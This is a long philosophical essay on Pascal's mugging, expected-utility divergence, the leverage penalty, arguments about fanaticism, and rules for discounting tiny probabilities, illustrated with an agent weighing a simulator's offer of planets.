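An expected value is a sum over all the hypotheses the agent considers, and a sum with infinitely many terms may not converge. Predictions don't have this problem, because an event's probability is at most 1 under any hypothesis, so hypotheses with tiny weights add very little. Utilities have no such limit. If the nth hypothesis has probability 2^-n and the agent would gain 3^n planets if it were true, it contributes 1.5^n to the sum, and every term is larger than the one before.

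The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent can enter a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back, which determines its utility. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The proof makes three assumptions:

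1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
2. These probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of them.
3. Utility is unbounded, and a program can verify this. More exactly, there is an unbounded computable function that the absolute value of the utility never falls below.

The expected utility of the new input then doesn't converge. The proof uses a sequence that grows faster than any program can follow:

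1. List all programs in order, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j gives for the new input. No computable function can stay above B. If one did, somebody could write a program that finds its own place in the list and gives an even larger number, which contradicts the definition of B. So B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each j, take the program that gives B(j). Build from it a hypothesis that fits all the results so far and predicts an outcome for the new input whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value.
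3. Because a program can do this building, the lower limits on the hypotheses' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate. Infinitely often, B(j) is larger than one divided by the limit.
4. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum can't converge.

So an agent with a computable utility function and a prior of this kind has convergent expected utilities only if the function is bounded. More evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses that prevent convergence are consistent with everything the agent has seen.

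De Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing forever. If there is no limit to how good things can get, and a program can verify this, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If things can also get bad without limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

These results are a bigger problem for expected-value reasoning than the mugging, which seems to show that the agent should pay. Infinitely many strange hypotheses with enormous stakes remain possible whether the agent pays or refuses, so neither option has a finite expected utility and the agent can't compare them.

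The second paper assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about your perception of your friends and family instead of the people themselves. The agent in the planet offer cares about real planets, including ones it will never see, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to that agent. De Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some other utility functions. It seems likely to extend to one that values planets, since a short program can describe a world with any of the enormous numbers of planets above.

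He writes that an agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can compute. One such function is the length of the shortest program that reproduces everything the agent perceives, which is unbounded but still has a finite expected value. He thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which changes what the agent values instead of what it believes.

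### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different prior in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Suppose the fate of n people depends on one person's decision. Only about one person in n can be in that position, so if you could be any of them, your chance of being that person is about 1/n. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty. Sharing the responsibility among ten people makes little difference, because it only multiplies the chance by ten.

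A 1/n chance of saving n people is worth one life on average, whether n is a thousand or 3^^^^3, so the size of the promise now cancels out. The mugger's offer is then worth about as much as an ordinary good deed.

The leverage penalty alone doesn't defeat the mugger. Saving one life for five dollars is still a bargain, and if you refuse, he can offer to save n/500 people for a penny, which is also worth one life on average. The infinite sum still fails too, because hypotheses worth one life each add up to 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties, so that a hypothesis's probability is reduced for both its complexity and its leverage.

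| Prior probability of an offer to save n people | Expected number saved |
|---|---|
| 2^-K (complexity only) | n × 2^-K, which has no limit |
| 1/n (leverage only) | 1 |
| 2^-K × 1/n (both) | 2^-K |

With both penalties, the expected numbers add up to no more than the weights of the programs do, so the sum should converge.

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* reaches a similar prior in a different way. It argues that if you know nothing about the size of the mugger's universe, you should give size n a weight of about 1/n. The chance that a universe of that size would simulate one exactly as large as ours also falls as 1/n, so the combined weight is 1/n², and larger promises become less attractive. The post defends this partly by claiming that a universe's complexity is proportional to its size, because a computer needs that much memory to run it. But the universal prior depends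 on the length of the program, not the memory it uses, so this argument replaces the usual prior instead of applying it correctly. The post concedes that its argument doesn't cover a mugger with unlimited resources. It says paying five dollars would still be a mistake in that case, because trying to take control of those resources would be worth far more.

Dai proposed a related remedy in the comments on the 2007 post. He would give less weight to each person in the mugger's story rather than make the story itself less probable. This weight, called the person's measure, would depend on how much information it takes to specify their universe and then find them in it. The measures of all the people a program generates can't add up to more than the program's own prior probability, so creating more people can't raise the total without limit.

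Yudkowsky asked whether, under the proposal, his value would fall as the universe expanded and he became harder to find, and whether he could raise it by building a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai said that Yudkowsky's value would fall, but that everybody else's would fall by the same factor. He considered the arrow a more serious problem, though it would also raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost as much. Dai was sceptical of the proposal, but thought that some discount was necessary for the sums to converge.

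### Refusing to believe the evidence

Yudkowsky's main objection to the leverage penalty is that it seems to make some facts impossible to learn. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex people and you refuse, because you put the chance that he can do it at one in a googolplex. Even if he then tears open the sky, you still refuse, because overcoming those odds would take evidence a googolplex times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. Yudkowsky generously estimates that a century of sensory experience could supply a ratio of at most 10^(10^26), which is far too small. Long before the evidence became strong enough, misfiring neurons would be a more likely explanation for it.

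The same thing would happen in science. A physicist might find simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data, but also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People on Earth now would then have enormous leverage, and her colleague would reject the equations solely because they imply this.

The penalty causes no such trouble at the scale of the observable universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived could affect about 10^80 centuries of future life. The prior chance of being one of those humans is then around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and anyone gets far more than that by looking around a room.

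There is also a partial answer for the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if he is telling the truth. The probability rises from 1/n to 10^9/n, which is still tiny, but multiplying it by the n lives at stake gives an expected gain of a billion lives. So you pay, and you would pay just as readily if he had named a larger number. Your decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, even though you remain almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", because an agent that pays while holding that belief is in a very odd state of mind.

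Yudkowsky would rather admit that the prior was wrong. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence favouring it by ten billion to one should doubt both the evidence and the original estimate, rather than settle on 10^-90. The mugger can't get the same effect by asking you to imagine the sky opening, because an imagined observation isn't evidence. Yudkowsky grants that revising the prior in this way is logically inconsistent, but thinks that reasoners without infinite computing power can't avoid it. He still favours the combined leverage and complexity penalty because he can't see a better candidate, but he leaves the problem open.

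*Finite or Unbounded Resources?* replies that an observation can be as improbable as the claim it supports. If a device picks a whole number at random between 1 and 3^^^^3 and you see it display a 7, you can believe that it picked 7. A commenter answered that you should instead conclude that your senses or memory had failed, because that is vastly more likely. The commenter seems right, since the paper's argument needs an observation that almost never happens by mistake, and nobody's senses are that reliable.

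### Refusing as a policy

*Pascal's Muggle Pays*, a 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and bases its own answer on the agent's policy. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money to robbers with guns. If people also paid anyone who named a large enough number, more people would name large numbers. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes this into account, so it refuses a stranger who only makes claims. It pays if he first tears open the sky, because someone who can do that has nothing to gain by lying for five dollars.

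A commenter objected that having fewer dishonest muggers is a benefit in the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving 3^^^3 people outweighs any such benefit. The author replied that the policy also affects similar agents in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords' own. This reply adds large stakes on the other side but doesn't show which side's stakes are larger, so the objection still stands for an agent with unbounded utility.

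The policy argument has some force against modest promises. If an agent were known to give up planets whenever someone described a generous enough simulator, many people would soon describe one, mostly because they wanted the planets.

### The penalty and the planet offer

Suppose the leverage penalty applies to planets as it does to people. Then the chance of being the one agent whose choice decides the fate of V planets is about 1/V. So s × V is about 1, and the agent roughly breaks even whether V is ten or a trillion. If the rewarding simulator also takes 20 more bits to describe than base reality, s × V falls to about one in a million, and the agent should refuse.

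As in Matolcsi's proposal, running more copies of the agent makes no difference, because each copy is then responsible for fewer planets.

This calculation treats the agent's position in base reality as an ordinary one, however, and an agent that controls many planets is already in a very unusual position. Take the simplest case, in which the agent's N planets make up its whole universe and the V planets make up the simulator's. The penalty is then about 1/N if the agent is in base reality and 1/V if it is in the simulation. What the agent sees fits both equally well. Let r be the weight of the simulator's world relative to the agent's own before either penalty. The odds that the agent is in the rewarding simulation are then r × N/V to 1, and the expected gain is

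V × (r × N/V) = r × N planets,

against a loss of one. The agent should accept if r is greater than 1/N. With a million planets, it should accept if the simulator's world has more than a millionth of the weight of its own.

V has dropped out, so a simulator can't improve its offer by living in a bigger universe. The agent compares the share of its own universe that it gives up with the share of the simulator's universe that it gets. If the simulator offers only a thousandth of its universe, its world needs a thousand times more weight to compensate. Matolcsi's winners face much the same comparison. Dai's richer universes also lose their special importance. A universe 10^30 times larger than ours might still be worth influencing, but it counts for no more than ours if the two have the same weight.

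Some offers may escape the penalty. Hanson counts only people who might have been in the agent's place, so his argument doesn't cover an offer of empty planets. Yudkowsky suggests counting every point in the network of causes and effects, which would cover them. But it is less clear why an agent should think of itself as a random draw from a collection that is mostly rock. On the prediction route, no chain of causes links the agent to the reward, so the penalty would have to be restated in terms of dependence.

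The more serious difficulty is that the agent may be wrong about the prior. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the leverage penalty is right, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a prior that depends only on description length. Suppose also that the rewarding simulator takes 30 extra bits to describe, and ignore the many planets the agent already controls. With V = 10^12, the 0.1% contributes 0.001 × 2^-30 × 10^12, or about 0.93 planets, which is almost enough to justify accepting by itself. With V = 10^13, it contributes 9.3 planets, which is more than enough.

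A commenter raised this point against *Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, and its author replied that if we allowed for such doubt about every scenario, our probabilities could no longer add up to 1. But the agent can allow for this doubt by taking a weighted average of two priors that each add up to 1, and the result also adds up to 1. The reply would be right if the agent instead added a fixed amount of doubt to each scenario separately.

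To rule out every possible V, then, the agent has to be completely certain of the penalty. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* similarly defends being extremely or even completely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It describes this as the most promising way to justify keeping your wallet, but acknowledges that such priors could still recommend some long shots. An agent that is completely certain, however, would stay certain even after seeing strong evidence to the contrary, such as the sky opening.

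## The case for pursuing unlikely gains without a threshold

An agent that isn't certain of the leverage penalty can't rely on its prior to keep s × V small. It has to decide what to do when s is tiny but V is large enough to make s × V large. Fanaticism is the view that it should pursue the prize however small s is, as long as V is big enough. Many people find this absurd. Its defenders reply that rejecting it leads to worse absurdities, and their best arguments don't assume that an agent should maximise expected value.

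### What fanaticism claims

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for sure.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on value is a fanatic, because a prize worth V with probability ε has a higher expected value than a sure gain of v whenever V is above v/ε. Someone who does put a limit on value can maximise expected value without being a fanatic. For example, if nothing can be worth more than 1,000 times as much as a single planet, then getting one planet for sure is better than any prize with a probability below 1/1,000.

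An agent can also be a fanatic without maximising the expected number of planets. An agent that does maximise it would give up one certain planet for a 10^-12 chance of more than 10^12 planets. A more cautious agent, whose utility is the square root of the number of planets, would require more than 10^24. So would an agent that squares the probability of the prize before multiplying it by the number of planets, a simple case of the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk. Both would still take the bet if the prize were large enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that an agent that follows either expected utility theory or Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if its utility has an upper limit.

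Wilkinson's example is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly save a life by handing out bednets. The other studies whether computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, could run happy minds in the very distant future. The chance that the donation leads to such minds existing might be one in 10^100. A fanatic would still fund the research if enough happy lives were at stake, even if the bednets would save a billion people.

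To explain why this seems so wrong, Wilkinson cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. The intuition against fanaticism may come from the same habit of rounding small chances down to zero, which is some reason to distrust it. But ignoring a 1% risk is plainly a mistake because events with a 1% chance happen all the time, and we have no comparable experience with chances of one in 10^100.

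Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value makes sense only for someone who can repeat a bet until the results average out, and nobody lives that long. Wilkinson accepts that this objection has force for self-interested choices but finds it less convincing for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless agents, and if enough of them made fanatical bets, some would eventually succeed.

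### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 693 of them the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it offers 10^50,000 years of life with probability 0.999^50,000, or about 1.9 × 10^-22. You have given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

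The particular numbers don't matter. As long as some large enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, the devil can lead you from any sure good to any probability above zero. That leaves three ways to respond:

- **Fanaticism.** You accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- **Timidity.** You refuse one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
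- **Denying transitivity.** You hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Someone who denies transitivity and prefers the first ticket to the last is easy to exploit. The devil can sell them back the first ticket for a small fee and start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't discuss this response in detail and aren't drawn to it, though they think the drawbacks of the other two responses make it reasonable to take this one more seriously.

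Wilkinson turns the same chain into an argument for fanaticism. He assumes that a large enough prize always makes up for multiplying the probability by some fixed proportion below 100%, perhaps 99.9999%. About 51 million such cuts take the probability from certainty to below 10^-22, and further cuts take it below any ε. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, fanaticism follows. Wilkinson doesn't consider this decisive, since someone might find it easier to give up the assumption than to accept fanaticism.

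### The price of refusing a trade

The most natural reason to refuse a trade is that value has an upper limit. If 10^10 extra years of life are already nearly as good as any number of years could be, multiplying them by ten adds almost nothing. (An agent could also refuse by ignoring every probability below a threshold.)

An upper limit also affects choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Suppose you can choose between two bets on a fair coin.

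| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years are close enough to the limit, the first bet is better. You would then give up an even chance of living 10^70 times longer to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. The problem is serious because our poor grasp of tiny probabilities can't explain why it seems implausible.

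Another of their cases starts with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The plan is then changed so that, where it would have saved 1,000, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement, since it gives a 9.9% chance of saving 9,000 more people and a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid view on which no number of lives at 9.9% is better than 1,000 lives at 10% has to reject at least one of these changes, even though the gain in each is 99 times as likely as the loss. Someone who believes in an upper limit on value can explain why a late change isn't worthwhile, but has to accept that a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people can matter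 less than a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

An upper limit also doesn't stop people from pursuing very unlikely gains. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that past generations lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly help everybody alive if the accepted history is true. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore rank higher, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

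Wilkinson poses a further dilemma for opponents of fanaticism. If they think that no prize at probability ε is better than 100 planets for sure, they have to say what they would give up for such a chance, if not 100 planets.

Someone might be willing to give up one planet for an ε chance of some value V, but refuse to give up 100 planets for an ε chance of 100 × V. They would then be judging two choices with the same structure differently because one is on a larger scale.

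If they wouldn't give up even a speck of dust, they avoid that inconsistency. But then there must be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than a speck of dust at the higher one. Wilkinson considers such extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability at least as absurd as fanaticism.

The first half of this dilemma shouldn't trouble someone who thinks value has an upper limit, because they reject Wilkinson's assumption that 100 times as many planets are 100 times as good. The second half is a stronger objection, but it applies to rules that ignore small probabilities, not to views with an upper limit.

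### Unaffected planets and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid agent must let things it can't affect change its choices. Their argument works equally well for planets. Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles, X and Y. X yields nine planets 99.9% of the time, and Y yields one planet the other 0.1% of the time. Whatever the agent chooses, a distant galaxy will have one extra planet in exactly the cases where X would yield planets.

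| | 99.9% of cases | 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy | 1 | 0 |
| X and distant galaxy | 10 | 0 |
| Y and distant galaxy | 1 | 1 |

X is obviously better than Y. But once the distant planet is included, the choice between them is the same as the devil's first trade, between a 99.9% chance of ten planets and one planet for sure. Anyone who refuses that trade must prefer Y here, even though the choice doesn't affect whether the distant planet exists. The same construction works for any trade a timid agent refuses.

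This resembles an old objection to the view that a population is better when its average life is better. On that view, whether you should have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they affect the average. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a version of this Egyptology objection.

For an agent with an upper limit on value, events in ancient Egypt can change which of two present gambles is better, because enough good things there would mean the world is already close to the limit. To avoid this, the agent needs what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two gambles never changes which is better. Some threshold rules satisfy this principle, so Wilkinson gives a second argument for agents that accept it.

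Suppose such an agent thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of V planets is no better than one planet for sure, however large V is. The agent doesn't know how much value the distant past contained, but knows it can't change this. Call this amount B, measured in planets, and consider the chance that B plus the agent's winnings reaches some target.

1. The sure planet makes the difference only if B falls short of the target by one planet or less.
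2. The gamble pays off only one time in a million, but it can then make up for a much larger shortfall.
3. If the agent's uncertainty about B is spread out widely enough, B is more than a million times as likely to fall short by more than one planet as by less. This can be true for every target at once.
4. With a large enough V, the gamble is then at least as likely as the sure planet to reach every target, and more likely to reach some.

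An option is surely better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, a principle called stochastic dominance. The agent must therefore prefer the gamble when it is uncertain about the past in this way, although it wouldn't if it knew what had happened. This holds only if the distribution gives substantial probability to extremely good and extremely bad pasts, and Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule that out.

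He makes the result more awkward by moving the example to the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose many years of research would reveal exactly how much value B represents. Background Independence implies that, whatever the research revealed, the agent would judge the gamble no better than the sure planet. The agent knows this before starting, yet it must prefer the gamble until the research is complete. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection. He finds this implication more absurd than fanaticism, so he concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease".

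### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Fanatics have a similar problem with a gamble that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n dollars if that takes n flips. With planets as the prize, the expected number is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

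which is infinite. More than 99% of the time, the gamble pays 128 planets or fewer. An agent that maximises the expected number of planets should nevertheless prefer it to any finite number for sure. Suppose the agent has played and won 2^n planets. Whatever n is, it would rather swap them for a ticket to a second, independent game. But before the first game, the two tickets were worth the same.

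Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic faces such gambles, whether or not it maximises expected value. Start with any prize x₀. A fanatic must accept that there is some x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for sure, some x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and so on without end. Now combine these into one gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. The 1/4 chance of x₂ is enough by itself to make the gamble better than x₁, the 1/8 chance of x₃ makes it better than x₂, and the series never ends. So the gamble is better than every prize it could pay. A fanatic therefore has to give up at least one of two principles:

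- If one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble. (Applied to this case, the gamble would be better than itself.)
- If one gamble is sure to turn out at least as well as another, it is at least as good.

According to *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2021), a person with preferences of this kind can't value the St Petersburg gamble the same as any possible outcome. The preferences also violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends a standard rule of decision theory to infinitely many cases. Under the standard rule, if you would prefer one option whichever of several things turned out to be true, you should prefer it before you find out which is true.

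Such gambles also undermine the arguments for fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) starts with Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two gambles never changes which is better. The distant-galaxy argument rests on this principle. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble, and let w be the number of planets it yields. Toss one extra coin, and define two more gambles by what they yield in each case.

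| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 2w | 2w |
| W + W | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of giving one planet, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. Each prize is one planet fewer than W gives with the same probability, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than having X here and Y there. But the last two rows are identical, so neither option can be better.

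If the number of planets is all that matters, Separability therefore contradicts stochastic dominance. Russell adapted the proof from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for risky welfare aggregation*, Goodsell (2021) had already used a similar gamble in population ethics, to argue against the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if they give every possible person the same prospect of welfare.

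A defender of the distant-galaxy argument could apply Separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. But the reason to believe it seems to be that distant events are irrelevant to our choices. That is equally a reason to believe unrestricted Separability, which now looks false. Russell leaves open whether anything justifies the restriction.

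He also describes a view that keeps Separability in full. On this view, what happens nearby and what happens far away have separate scales of value, each with its own upper limit, and total value is the sum of the two. Total value is therefore limited too, so the view isn't fanatical. Distant planets never affect a choice between nearby gambles. The drawback is that once the distant part is near its limit, no number of extra planets there can make up for a large loss here.

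The Indology objection fares no better in its general form. It relies on the principle that if one option wouldn't be better than another whatever you learned, it isn't better now. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg gambles, and we add one planet to every prize in the second. The second is then better by stochastic dominance. But whatever it pays will be a finite number of planets, which is never better than the first gamble while that gamble is unplayed. So a fanatic violates the principle too. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. He adds that they also rule out outcomes that can't be compared, such as a mountain hike and a moving play when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

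These results show that people who accept fanaticism, like its opponents, break the principles behind the two objections. They don't show that fanaticism is false, and Russell says he doesn't know whether it is. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be justified despite Russell's and Goodsell's objections.

Restricting the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes does little to help an agent considering what simulators might offer. Unless the agent rules out all but finitely many values of V, it faces a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, as de Blanc's agents did. The restricted principles do not apply to that gamble, and the unrestricted ones count against fanaticism.

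### What a fanatic does with the planet offer

Suppose a fanatic owns N planets and thinks there is some fixed probability s, above zero, that a rewarding simulator is running it. For some large enough V, the fanatic prefers a chance s of V planets to N planets for sure. Since accepting the simulator's offer of V planets gives it at least that chance, and refusing leaves it with at most N planets, it must accept, however small s is.

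The argument works just as well if the simulator asks for all N planets instead of one, provided V is large enough. Fanaticism by itself doesn't determine how large V must be. An agent that maximises the expected number of planets would give up one planet only if V is above (1 − s)/s, but a more cautious fanatic may require a far larger V.

Fanaticism also doesn't require the agent to believe larger promises as readily as smaller ones. Under the definition, the probability is fixed first, and some prize is then large enough for it. A simulator names its prize first, so s may fall as V rises. If the leverage penalty keeps s × V below one planet for every V, a fanatic that maximises the expected number of planets can refuse every such offer. It also has to consider simulators that would reward it for keeping the planet, and it can't dismiss them just because they are unlikely.

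If the reward is infinite, we don't need to ask how large V is. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. It already prefers the same chance of some finite reward to that good, and an infinite reward is better still. With one more plausible assumption, it must also prefer a higher chance of an infinite reward to a lower one, whatever finite goods come with the lower chance.

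They imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that no infinite reward is possible, and who can either build a utopia or keep searching for such a reward. If these descendants pursue unlikely gains without a threshold, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search, and no failure will stop them unless it makes them completely certain that none is possible. Likewise, a fanatic with many planets might turn down a trillion planets from one simulator because accepting would slightly reduce its chance of finding another that could offer infinitely many.

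An agent that thinks value probably has an upper limit may still have to act like a fanatic. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that value is limited and 0.1% sure that it isn't, and it deals with this doubt by maximising expected utility. Suppose it also prefers one option to another whenever every theory it takes seriously ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that its overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities under each theory, with every weight above zero. If the utility under one theory has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the agent is a fanatic. It can avoid this by acting only on the theory it thinks most likely, but then it ignores the chance that this theory is wrong.

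## Rules that keep tiny probabilities from deciding

An agent that finds fanaticism unacceptable needs a rule for turning down the simulator when s is tiny and V is vast. It could ignore very small probabilities or cap how much any outcome is worth. It could also stop maximising expected value and reject only options that are worse than some alternative in a very strong sense.

### Ignoring small probabilities

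Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg gamble, also proposed the oldest remedy for it, which is to ignore very improbable outcomes, however much they would pay. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists some thresholds suggested since. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37.

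Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we ought to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, since people who don't can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". He would ignore, for example, the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, about 1 in 10^15. Nicholas Smith makes a weaker claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). According to Kosonen, he thinks that ignoring small probabilities is permissible but not required, that the threshold can differ between situations, and that it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Smith wanted a definite value for the Pasadena game, which is related to the St Petersburg gamble and has an undefined expected value.

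Suppose the simulator offers 10^13 planets and s is 10^-12, so the expected gain is ten planets. An agent using Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold refuses, however much the simulator promises. An agent using Monton's threshold, the chance of fifty tails in a row, accepts, because 10^-12 is about a thousand times larger. Monton's threshold does rule out the offer from Bostrom's mugger, whose promise Pascal believed with probability 10^-16. Smith's version may not help here, because an offer with one promised V has only finitely many outcomes.

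Any particular threshold looks arbitrary and, as Wilkinson objected, makes the agent extremely sensitive to tiny differences in s. Monton replies that the threshold is subjective, so each person can choose their own. Kosonen finds that reasonable for someone's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is better. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* instead defends treating tiny probabilities as zero on epistemic grounds. A threshold would be less arbitrary if it marked the point where an agent could no longer tell one small probability from another, though it would then move as the agent learned more.

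### Dropping outcomes or cutting off tails

The simplest threshold rule deletes every outcome with a probability below the threshold and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Kosonen shows several problems with this rule. If the agent describes outcomes in enough detail, each falls below the threshold. The agent can avoid this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it is indifferent between them. But this doesn't help if a dart lands on a board where every point pays a different amount, because each outcome has probability zero and the rule deletes them all.

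The rule also makes the agent indifferent to gifts. If a simulator asks for nothing in return and s is below the threshold, the rule ranks accepting and refusing equally, even though accepting can't do worse and might do better. The agent could use the deleted outcomes to break ties, but that doesn't help with the next example, in which the threshold is 3% and the prizes are planets.

| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
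|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

B is at least as good as A in every column and better in one. The chance of 100 planets is 1% under A and 2% under B, so the rule deletes that prize from both. This leaves A with a 50/99 chance of ten planets, worth 5.05, and B with a 49/98 chance, worth 5, so the rule ranks A above B.

Ignoring improbable states of the world, instead of improbable outcomes, gives the right answer here but can make preferences circular. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100. When the agent compares two gambles, it groups the numbers that give the same pair of prizes and ignores any group with a probability below 2%.

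- Gamble A pays 1,000 planets on a 1 or a 2, and B always pays ten. The agent prefers A, because a 2% chance is just large enough to count.
- Gamble C pays 1,000 planets on a 1 and one planet otherwise. The agent prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of a 1.
- Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 now give different pairs of prizes, so the agent ignores both. On every other number C pays one planet and A pays nothing, so it prefers C to A.

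Monton would add a dominance rule to his threshold, so that the agent never picks an option that is worse than another in some states and better in none. Kosonen considers a rule that removes dominated options before applying a threshold, and thinks it would work but seems ad hoc.

She finds tail discounting more plausible. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If two gambles are then equal, the agent compares their full expected values. In the table above, A and B are equal after this trimming, and the tiebreak favours B.

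Cutting off tails can give a different answer from dropping improbable outcomes when the agent doesn't know how generous a simulator would be. Suppose the agent's threshold is one in a million, and it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a simulator that would pay between 1,000,001 and 1,010,000 planets, with every amount equally likely. Each amount then has a probability of 1 in 10 million. An agent that drops improbable outcomes ignores all 10,000 amounts and refuses the trade, while one that cuts off tails ignores only the ten largest and accepts. Accepting seems right, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million planets is too likely to count as a Pascal's mugging.

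Tail discounting also has a weakness. Suppose the agent already thinks it has a 1% chance of ending up with 10^13 planets for reasons unconnected with any simulator. That outcome is too likely for tail discounting to ignore. If a simulator raises that chance by 10^-12, the agent counts the increase in full and gives up its planet. It could avoid this by applying the threshold to gains and losses relative to doing nothing. But Kosonen notes, following Wilkinson, that a rule of this kind must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

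### Small risks that add up

A 1% risk of disaster per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a billion would take this risk seriously when considering the century as a whole, but ignore it when considering each minute separately. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable states inevitably depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

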